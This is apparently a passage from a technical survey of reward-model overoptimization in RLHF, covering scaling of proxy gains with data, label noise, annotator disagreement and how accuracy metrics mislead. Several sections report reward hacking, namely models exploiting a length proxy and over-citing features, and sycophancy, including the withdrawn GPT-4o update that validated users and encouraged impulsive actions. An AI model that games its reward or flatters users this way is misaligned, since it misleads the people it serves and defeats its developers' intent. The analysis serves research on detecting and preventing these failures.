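The KL part, σ√(2K), is the limit given earlier for normally distributed rewards. The bound K/t + tσ²/2 holds for every positive t, and σ√(2K) is its smallest value.

The data bound comes from counting the compared responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives only the average reward. The policy's gain over the average is therefore at most Z, the amount by which the best compared response that suits the prompt exceeds the average, or zero if none does. The average of e^(tZ) is at most the sum of the averages for the individual candidates, plus 1 for the case of no gain, and this total is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logs and dividing by t bounds the average gain by log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.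 This is the KL expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so minimizing it over t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to the limit. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws up to e^K of the ranked responses that suit it and returns the highest. This costs at most K nats. When K and p√(2M) are both large, the gain is close to

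σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

Ranking only √(2M) responses instead of using 2M halves the logarithm, so the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. If the labels are noisy, the researchers rank responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. The noise averages out as each response is compared with more of the others, and the upper bound stays the same.

The theory explains where gains stop, but not why true reward falls afterwards. The proxy in the construction scores each response by its expected true reward given the data. With this proxy, a larger KL budget cannot lower the expected true reward, so the curve levels off. True reward declines only if the proxy's scores are more extreme than the data justify, as with the proxy that gives an unlimited score to the winner of a single comparison.

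The theory also makes the strong assumption that rewards are independent, which implies that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models learn features that carry over to new responses, and developers rely on this. In the theory, p has to represent this generalization, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset.

### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter Llama gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed Qwen3-4B policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-n with n up to 8,192. They also tested tilting, which reweights the same responses to imitate the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

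For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any level of optimization. They fitted a + b·f(M) to these peaks for four choices of the function f. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each fit explains, for some of the runs.

| Proxy | Labels | Optimizer | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | noise-free | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
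| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | noise-free | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M, but the evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. With the smallest proxy, the difference isn't statistically significant, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, √(log M) fits significantly better. The two functions are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If the two curves match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. The main reason to prefer √(log M) is theoretical, but the theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, and the scores for four sample prompts were visibly skewed.

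For the noisy runs, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Peak reward still grew with M in nearly the same way. The noise could still have done harm despite the good fit, since a and b can both change without lowering R², and the paper doesn't report their values. Bradley–Terry noise is also relatively mild for its rate, because it mostly reverses pairs whose rewards are close.

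The law doesn't show what happens when labelers compare more responses to the same prompts, because M grew only by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the fits measure the value of more prompts as much as that of more comparisons. The researchers also used gold scores to find the best n for each proxy. A developer without a gold model would have to guess n and would usually end up below the peak gold score.

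The smooth growth from 600 comparisons upwards also contrasts with the 2,000-comparison threshold that Gao and colleagues found. Newer language models may need fewer examples to learn what a preference label means, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

### What ten times more data buys

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 would raise it by 15%, going from 10,000 to 100,000 by 12%, and going from 100,000 to a million by 10%. The constant a in the fitted formula changes these percentages, but for any a and b, each tenfold increase adds about a tenth less to the gain than the one before and requires ten times as many new comparisons.

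More data brings its full benefit only if the developer also optimizes harder. Multiplying the amount of data, M, by ten adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the data term in the upper bound. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, this corresponds to ten times as many draws. The construction that nearly reaches the bound allows only half as many extra nats, or about three times as many draws as before.

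Suppose p is 0.001 and a developer has 100,000 comparisons. The data term is log(201), or 5.3 nats, which limits the gain to 3.26σ. With a million comparisons, the data term is 7.6 nats and the limit is 3.90σ. But if the developer stays at best-of-1,000, the KL budget is only 5.9 nats, so the limit rises to just 3.44σ and the developer loses most of the benefit of the new data. A developer who already optimizes well beyond what the data support should instead collect more data or stop sooner.

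### How far a gold model can stand for people

A gold model lets researchers measure the gap between proxy and gold scores, but not the gap between gold scores and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues describe this second gap as a separate source of overoptimization that their experiments leave out. For example, labelers may choose a response that only appears to do what they want. If the gold model and the proxy both learned to reward that appearance, a policy that exploits it will keep raising both scores while real quality falls.

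Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. Using models from different developers, as Aouad and colleagues did, probably reduces shared errors but can't remove those that come from similar training text or labelers. These shared errors can make a proxy look better on a gold curve than it is. The same proxy can also look worse than it is, because every gold model has peculiarities that no person shares, and a proxy that fails to copy them loses gold reward without losing anything of value.

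Gold labels are also more consistent than human labels, which can change the shape of the curve. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlpacaFarm* with 10,000 pairs of responses and three sources of labels: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators built from different models and prompts, with 25% of the pool's labels flipped at random. They trained a reward model on the labels from each source and optimized a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model against it.

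With labels from crowdworkers or the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. With GPT-4's labels they didn't fall. An experimenter who relied on GPT-4 would have concluded that best-of-1,024 was much better than PPO, whereas with human labels PPO was better. Checking GPT-4's agreement with people didn't reveal the problem, because the GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three human labelers about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as another person did. But its labels lacked the variability of human labels. A single label differed from the majority of three others from the same source 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy pool and only 10% for GPT-4.

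Dubois and colleagues then tested the effects of using multiple annotators and flipping labels separately. The win rate did not fall with the 13 annotators' labels when none were flipped, but it did fall with GPT-4's labels when flips were added. Of the flip rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that caused overoptimization. Random flips therefore accounted for most of the effect.

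Gold reward can fall even without label noise. Gao and colleagues saw this happen with noise-free labels, but many of their proxies were tiny compared with the gold model. The AlpacaFarm proxies had 7 billion parameters and may have copied GPT-4's consistent choices well enough to avoid a decline even with 1,024 draws. Weak proxies and noisy labels both lead to errors that optimization can exploit, so an experiment with a strong proxy and clean labels is likely to understate the problem.

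Adding realistic noise to the simulated labels made the simulator better for comparing methods but worse for training a model. Crowdworkers preferred the base model's responses to those of a reference model 44% of the time. That rate was 43% after PPO on the noisy simulated labels, 50% after PPO on GPT-4's labels, and 55% after PPO on human labels. The noisy simulator still ranked the methods almost exactly as the human experiments did.

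### Curves measured against checkable answers

Tasks with checkable answers don't need a gold model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy that rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score rose throughout training, from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

The model had mostly stopped answering, rather than become worse at law. Before training, 90% of its responses ended with the required "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and afterwards only 11% did. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that point. The model learned to use all the available tokens, so the limit usually cut off the final answer. On the roughly 35 questions it did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before, but that is too few answers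 to establish an improvement. Sahoo and Shenk didn't repeat the test with a higher limit, so they can't say whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

The run shows that accuracy can fall almost to zero while the proxy score rises. It is weaker evidence about ordinary reward models, because the researchers built this proxy by hand from three surface features and trained with only one random seed. Accuracy also did not rise at first. On a smaller test set, it was 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45.

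Even here, someone has to decide what counts as true reward. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The model's score fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03, because it had been wrong almost as often as it was right. Whether training did severe or minor damage depends on whether giving no answer is as bad as giving a wrong one.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, could compute a more detailed true reward. Their task uses small programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions on the basis of ten features. A language model has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, the researchers can work out exactly which ones mattered in each case. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against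 the exact reward and against several flawed versions of it:

| Training reward | Final score on the training reward | Final true reward (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | same as true reward | 0.871 (mean of two runs) |
| Are the cited features enough to determine the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Does the explanation cite the features that matter, ignoring any extras? | 0.974 | 0.692 |
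| Is the stated decision correct? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Two of the rewards ignore extra features, and the model exploited them by citing too many. In one response it cited eight when only three had determined the decision. The reward for a correct decision failed because almost every response already stated the right decision. In 137 of the 150 training steps, all responses got the same score, so the model had nothing to learn from. Another proxy did not distinguish between three related features, but this did no visible harm. The model trained on it reached 0.844 in one run, compared with 0.838 for the model trained on the exact reward with the same seed.

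True reward fell by much less than the regret in these runs, so a developer who looks only for a peak and a decline would miss most of the loss. With the proxy that checked only whether the cited features were enough, true reward fell by 0.064 from its starting point, but the policy ended 0.204 below the one trained on the exact reward. With the proxy that checked only the decision, true reward barely changed, but the regret was 0.157.

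Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and training settings. The proxy that checked whether the cited features were enough did worse than the exact reward in all ten repetitions, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The size of the gap varied and didn't match the original runs. Five attempts to explain the variation, all planned in advance, were inconclusive.

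## What accuracy against noisy labels measures

Arunkumar and colleagues could compute the right answer in every test case. Developers who train on human preferences usually have to test the proxy against more labels from the same people who labeled the training data. Errors in the training labels make the proxy worse, while errors in the test labels distort only its measured accuracy. A developer who measures 70% accuracy can't tell from that number alone whether the proxy is poor or the test labels are unreliable.

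### Random flips

Suppose each test label is wrong with probability η, regardless of the pair and of what the proxy does with it. A proxy with true accuracy a matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + (1 − 2η) × a.

With η = 0.25, a proxy with a true accuracy of 80% scores 65% against the noisy labels, one with 90% scores 70%, and a perfect one scores 75%. The noise halves the difference between the first two from ten points to five. In the normal model described earlier, those two proxies would capture 81% and 95% of the achievable gain.

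They are also hard to detect. Suppose the developer tests each proxy on its own random sample of n pairs and wants the expected difference to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two measured accuracies, this requires

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With perfect labels, n is 96 pairs, and with noisy ones it is about 670, seven times as many. The noisy labels halve the difference in accuracy, which multiplies n by four, and the rest of the increase comes from the larger sampling error of accuracies closer to 50%. At these sample sizes, the test has only about an even chance of reaching significance. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly twice as many pairs in both cases.

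Testing both proxies on the same pairs takes fewer pairs than testing them on separate sets, because pairs that both rank the same way cancel out of the difference in accuracy. If the better proxy correctly ranks every pair that the worse one does, about 35 pairs with clean labels or 150 with noisy labels are enough to detect the difference.

### What annotator agreement implies

Developers rarely know η, but they can estimate it by having two people label the same pairs. If both people err independently at rate η,

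agreement = (1 − η)² + η².

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an agreement of 73% between InstructGPT labelers. Solving the equation gives η of about 0.16, so a perfect proxy would match about 84% of the labels. The ceiling on a proxy's accuracy is higher than the labelers' agreement with each other because either of two labelers may be wrong, whereas only the labeler can be wrong in a comparison with a perfect proxy.

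According to the formula, the InstructGPT reward model's measured accuracy of 72.4% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 83%. A perfect proxy would have scored more than 11 points higher on the same labels, so the model still had room to improve even though its measured accuracy looks like human performance.

The 84% ceiling is optimistic because it assumes that labelers are equally likely to err on every pair. If they are always right on 46% of pairs and guess at random on the other 54%, they still agree 73% of the time, but a perfect proxy matches only 73% of the labels. So 73% agreement is consistent with any ceiling between 73% and 84%, even if labelers err independently and are right at least half the time on every pair.

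### Why random flips preserve the ranking

If η is the same for every pair and below one half, measured accuracy increases linearly with true accuracy. The noise shrinks the differences between proxies but doesn't change their order, so a developer with enough test pairs will still pick the most accurate one.

In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove a related result for classifiers with any number of classes. They assume that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, and that the correct label is always more common than any particular wrong one. The highest possible accuracy on noisy labels is then one minus the noise rate, and a classifier that approaches this maximum approaches perfect true accuracy. They conclude that a noisy validation set is reliable for choosing between models. In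 image-classification experiments, they used noisy labels to select a "teacher" model and retrained a "student" from it, and this method outperformed many existing ones.

Their theorem identifies the best classifier, but if some classes have noisier labels than others, it doesn't guarantee that accuracy on noisy labels ranks two imperfect classifiers in the same order as accuracy on correct labels. This matters little for preference pairs, where the two classes are "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". A proxy that scores each response separately gives the same scores in either position, so if the positions are random, labelers who favor the first response don't change the ranking of proxies.

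Chen and colleagues also calculate that, with 99% confidence, a validation set of 1,000 examples overstates accuracy on the noisy labels by at most 4.8 percentage points. With η = 0.25, this corresponds to 9.6 points of true accuracy, almost the whole difference between the two proxies above.

### When close pairs have noisier labels

In practice, η probably varies from pair to pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) instead assumes that annotators are right more often when the true rewards are further apart. The Bradley–Terry model has the same property.

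This can reverse the ranking of two proxies. In the next table, half the pairs are easy to label and half are hard, and within each half the label errors are random.

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Proxy A, true accuracy | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Proxy A, measured accuracy | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Proxy B, true accuracy | 90% | 80% | 85% |
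| Proxy B, measured accuracy | 86% | 56% | 71% |

Proxy B's true accuracy is ten points higher than proxy A's, but A's measured accuracy is 1.5 points higher than B's. Getting a pair right instead of wrong raises the expected measured accuracy in proportion to 1 − 2η, which is 0.9 for an easy pair and 0.2 for a hard one. An easy pair therefore counts 4.5 times as much, and A's 10-point lead on easy pairs outweighs B's 30-point lead on hard ones. A larger test would only make the wrong ranking look more certain, with A's lead reaching the usual significance threshold at about 7,000 pairs per proxy.

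This weighting is partly an advantage. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the weight 1 − 2η is 0.76 for a pair whose true rewards differ by 2 and only 0.05 for a pair whose rewards differ by 0.1. Noisy accuracy therefore gives little weight to mistakes that do little harm, which partly answers Shang and colleagues' complaint that accuracy counts all misrankings equally, however harmful they are. But labels can also be unreliable when the difference is large, for example when one of two programs contains a bug that most labelers would miss. Such a pair gets little weight even though misranking it is harmful.

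The weighting is also a poor match for optimization, because the best responses to a prompt tend to be close in quality. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 6 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Two random responses differ by 2 on average, and a labeler comparing responses that far apart picks the better one 88% of the time. The best two of 16 responses differ by only 0.35 on average, and at that distance the labeler is right 59% of the time. Best-of-16 depends on these close comparisons, which accuracy against noisy labels on random pairs hardly reflects. The best responses would be further apart if a few were exceptionally good.

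Training can have a similar effect, because it makes a policy's responses more alike. Sun and colleagues calculate how often labels are correct when both responses come from the same model and their rewards follow a normal distribution. At one level of annotator skill, 78% of labels are correct, and halving the spread of the rewards lowers this to 67%. Labels can therefore become less reliable as a policy improves, even if the annotators are as careful as before.

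Sun and colleagues also prove that if a proxy agrees closely enough with noisy labels, it must agree with the true order on most pairs. The guarantee requires a measured accuracy above 85%, which even a perfect proxy couldn't reach if label noise caps measured accuracy at 84%.

### Disagreement that is not error

So far we have assumed that one response in each pair is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why annotators disagree in two datasets with several labels per pair. Annotators preferred different responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

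The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth of both. Mistakes in the responses were a factor in only 14% and 24%, respectively. One prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. Careful annotators could disagree about which response is better, because one describes the server in the first person, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input.

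Reward models tend to strongly favor one response even when annotators see little difference. Zhang and colleagues tested a large public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, on MultiPref. Its scores implied an average preference probability of 84% for the response it scored higher on pairs where annotators agreed, and 76% on pairs that most annotators had labeled as ties.

Replacing crowdworkers with experts doesn't necessarily produce agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts on eight factors. A standard measure of reliability, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their average ratings differed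 by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so some were consistently stricter than others.

In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized cultural context. Averaging their ratings gives a compromise that may not match anyone's view of good care, and adding more psychiatrists would only make the estimate of that compromise more precise. Training and a rubric don't always remove such differences, though three people are too few to show how common they are.

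The choice of annotators can also change which response is labeled better. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each MultiPref pair, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties, and preferred opposite responses on 9.2%. Ignoring ties, we would see a similar number of reversals if each annotator made independent errors about 18% of the time, so the reversals alone don't prove that experts have different standards.

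Despite these differences, both groups' labels ranked the dataset's six language models in the same order. Jha attributes this largely to the small number of models. Switching to the other group's labels typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, which Jha estimates would change a six-model ranking 28% of the time and a ten-model ranking 86% of the time. Jha didn't rank reward models, but a developer choosing between several proxies with similar measured accuracy faces the same problem.

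One of Jha's results doesn't fit the idea that close pairs are noisier. Across all of MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers disagreed between 48% and 51% of the time, regardless of how close the two models being compared were in quality. But this is weak evidence about individual pairs, because a good model and a poor one can write equally good answers to a particular prompt.

### A bias that labels and proxy share

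Label errors make accuracy against those labels more misleading when the proxy makes the same errors. Suppose labelers favor long responses, so they label 95% of pairs correctly when the better response is longer, but only 40% when it is shorter. Half the pairs are of each type.

| | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-favoring proxy, true accuracy | 100% | 30% | 65% |
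| Length-favoring proxy, measured accuracy | 95% | 54% | 74.5% |
| Unbiased proxy, true accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Unbiased proxy, measured accuracy | 81.5% | 43% | 62% |
| Perfect proxy, measured accuracy | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |

The length-favoring proxy has higher measured accuracy than a perfect proxy. When the better response is shorter, most labels are wrong, so a proxy that also ranks the longer response higher agrees with more of them. The labels on these pairs violate Chen and colleagues' requirement that correct labels outnumber wrong ones.

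Annotator agreement would not reveal this bias, because two independent labelers who share it would agree on 71% of pairs, the same rate as the labelers in the earlier example with easy and hard pairs. A developer who assumed that labels were flipped at random would calculate that the length-favoring proxy has a true accuracy of 88%, when it is 65%.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, is a well-studied bias of this kind. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace it from the labels to the policy. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they consider pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. They take the log-odds that labelers prefer the agreeing response and average these over all such pairs. If labelers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward favors agreement on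 average exactly when this average is positive. A majority for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive average, because overwhelming preferences for a few corrections can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

Optimization can turn a small bias in the labels into a large one in the policy, as with the 4–3 vote on the wedding summaries. Suppose labelers choose any agreeing response over any correction 60% of the time, and the base policy agrees with the false belief in 30% of its responses. The optimal policy under a KL penalty then agrees 39% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.1. If the same people label a test set of such pairs, a proxy that always prefers the agreeing response would score 60% accuracy, and one that always prefers the correction would score 40%.

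To see how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues took many prompts containing a false belief and generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the responses with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

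People may also like sycophancy when it is bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants read AI responses about an invented conflict, and in the other they discussed a real one from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got sycophantic responses were more convinced that they, or the person in the story, were in the right, and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses about 9% higher in quality. A developer who used such ratings as labels would train the proxy to prefer the harmful responses, and the proxy would still appear accurate when tested against more ratings of the same kind.

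### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the problem, because such feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

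OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model also seemed to like it. These trials rely on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so their results shared much of the bias of the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

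This case resembles the length example, with agreement in place of length, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings alone. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and published no accuracy figures for its reward models.

### Noise in the training labels

In theory, random errors in the training labels do little harm. If people prefer a response with probability p, flipping labels at a rate η below one half changes this to η + (1 − 2η)p, which is closer to one half but still on the same side. With unlimited data, the proxy would therefore still rank responses correctly, but with smaller score gaps. If people choose one response 95% of the time, the fitted score gap is 2.9. With 30% of labels flipped, they appear to choose it 68% of the time, and the gap falls to 0.75. Best-of-n would still pick the same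 response, but reinforcement learning with a fixed β would change the policy less.

Experiments partly confirm this. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of their highest accuracy, while their implied probabilities moved towards 50%. On one dataset, calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, so the noise improved the proxy by that measure.

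The percentages understate the loss in accuracy, since random guessing would score 50%, which is 71% of an accuracy of 70%. A proxy that kept only 79% of that accuracy would have lost most of what it had learned. The result also depends on how researchers judge the proxy. Peak reward still grew with the amount of data in Aouad and colleagues' runs with 33.6% of labels changed.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that a proxy can change while its accuracy stays nearly the same. Wu trained a smaller and a larger reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs, with different shares of the labels flipped. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the resulting proxy ordered 11% of test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. The average score gap fell to half its original size when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for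 the larger one.

Random label errors can also make a proxy's errors more systematic. In Wu's experiments, flipping 30% of the labels raised the correlation between a response's score and its length from 0.16 to 0.29. Policies can exploit a bias toward longer responses much more easily than scattered errors, so random label noise may cause more regret than its effect on accuracy suggests.

Wu used best-of-n to test how flipped labels affect optimization, with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The proxy trained on the original labels served as the gold model. The gain in gold reward shrank as the share of flipped labels rose and disappeared at 50%, while every proxy's own score kept rising with n. But at 50% the labels contain no information and accuracy had also fallen to chance, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed that failure.

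Wu also varied which 30% of labels to flip. Flipping the pairs with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, while flipping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. This suggests that errors on close pairs are especially harmful, but the test is harsher than ordinary noise, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas a labeler who can't tell two responses apart is wrong about half the time.

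### What better labels can repair

Labeling each pair several times and taking the majority reduces random errors. If each label is wrong 25% of the time and labelers err independently, the majority of three is wrong 16% of the time and the majority of five 10%. But labeling new pairs is usually a more efficient way to tell proxies apart. Separating the 80% and 90% proxies takes about 670 labels with one label per pair, but about 930 labels with three per pair (310 pairs).

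Repetition is more useful when some pairs are noisier than others. The next table shows the measured accuracy of proxies A and B from the example with easy and hard pairs:

| Labels per pair | Proxy A (true accuracy 75%) | Proxy B (true accuracy 85%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 75.4% |
| 25 | 75.0% | 80.4% |

With three labels per pair, the wrong proxy still scores higher, and with five, the right one is barely ahead. A developer can save effort by collecting extra labels only for pairs that the two proxies rank differently, because the others don't affect the comparison.

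A cheaper option is to estimate η separately for easy and hard pairs, from how often annotators agree on each, and then correct each measured accuracy:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − η) / (1 − 2η).

For proxy B on hard pairs, this gives (0.56 − 0.40)/0.20, or 80%, which is its true accuracy. But dividing by 0.20 multiplies the sampling error by five, so the developer needs many hard pairs for a precise estimate.

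Adjudication replaces doubtful labels with more careful ones. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge whether AI agents have completed tasks on a computer, three annotators independently judged each attempt and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. This took about 800 hours. A small adjudicated set can be worth the effort, because 96 clean pairs are as useful as 670 noisy ones for telling the 80% proxy from the 90% proxy. Comparing the adjudicated labels with the original ones also gives a direct estimate of η.

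This works best when an adjudicator can settle the dispute by checking facts, as is usually possible for a computer task. For the three psychiatrists, an adjudicator would have to choose between their philosophies. Written reasons are also weaker evidence than they seem. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between AI responses and then justified their choices, but on some trials the screen showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Annotators may do better if they write their reasons while both responses are still visible, but Wu didn't test this.

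Other methods correct the training itself. If developers know the rate η of random flips, they can replace the loss on each pair with

[(1 − η) × (loss for the recorded label) − η × (loss for the opposite label)] / (1 − 2η).

Averaged over the label flips, this equals the loss on the correct label. It keeps the score gaps from shrinking but makes the training signal more variable, so it doesn't recover the information the noise destroyed.

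A single error rate doesn't describe noise that varies from pair to pair. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) therefore includes a test in which pairs with similar scores are more likely to be mislabeled, at average error rates of 20% and 40%. Its corrected versions of direct preference optimization also performed well in this test. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead let training ignore a fixed share of labels that don't fit those of similar responses.

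Both approaches need an estimate of how much noise there is, and estimates vary. Pan and colleagues used an automatic tool to flag suspicious labels, and it flagged 39% of those in HH-RLHF. That is plausible, because Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on that dataset, which implies an error rate of 37% if the researchers were always right, or 25% if they erred as often as the annotators. But the same tool flagged only 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, while annotators of its successor, HelpSteer2, had diverging preferences on 24% of pairs.

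Developers can also ask annotators how much better one response is than the other. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on graded labels, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better", and estimate from the data how large a score gap each grade represents. On new pairs, their models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. Graded labels let annotators report a near-tie instead of picking a winner, so developers can separate close pairs from clear ones in a test.

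None of these methods removes a bias that most labelers share. Taking the majority of repeated labels makes it worse. In the length example, single labels are wrong on 60% of pairs whose better response is shorter, and the majority of five labels is wrong on 68%. Biased labels are also consistent with one another, so a method that discards inconsistent labels may discard the correct ones. Developers have to test for a suspected bias directly, for example by checking the proxy on pairs of equal length, or on pairs where a true answer contradicts the user. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

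## Which evaluations predict the quality of the trained policy

The most reliable way to compare reward models is to train a policy against each one and judge the results, but this takes too much compute to repeat for every candidate. Developers mostly rely on benchmark accuracy instead, which requires less. Several groups have tested how well accuracy and other metrics predict the quality of the trained policy, with results ranging from a strong relationship to almost none.

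### Testing a metric

The test has five steps:

1. Collect a set of proxies.
2. Score each proxy with the metric, such as accuracy on a fixed test set.
3. Optimize the same base policy against each proxy.
4. Measure the true reward of each resulting policy.
5. Compute the correlation between the metric and the true reward.

Only the proxy should differ between runs, so researchers have to keep the base policy, prompts, algorithm and amount of optimization fixed. The amount of optimization is hard to keep fixed in reinforcement learning, because a proxy with larger scores moves the policy further from the base policy at the same β. Training is also partly random, so a single run per proxy adds noise to step 4.

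Step 3 is expensive, and most studies use nine to 14 proxies. With nine, a correlation must exceed 0.67 to differ significantly from zero, and with 13 it must exceed 0.55. A researcher who tries dozens of metrics on nine proxies will probably find one that correlates well by chance.

A developer also cares more about which proxy ranks first than about the whole ranking. Some studies therefore report the quality of the policy the developer would get from the proxy that scores best on the metric.

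### Accuracy in a controlled experiment

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, and optimized the Llama model on the benchmark's 2,733 distinct prompts. They measured policy quality by the normalized drop ratio, which is the gain from training on the proxy divided by the gain from training on the gold model.

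| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy quality | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

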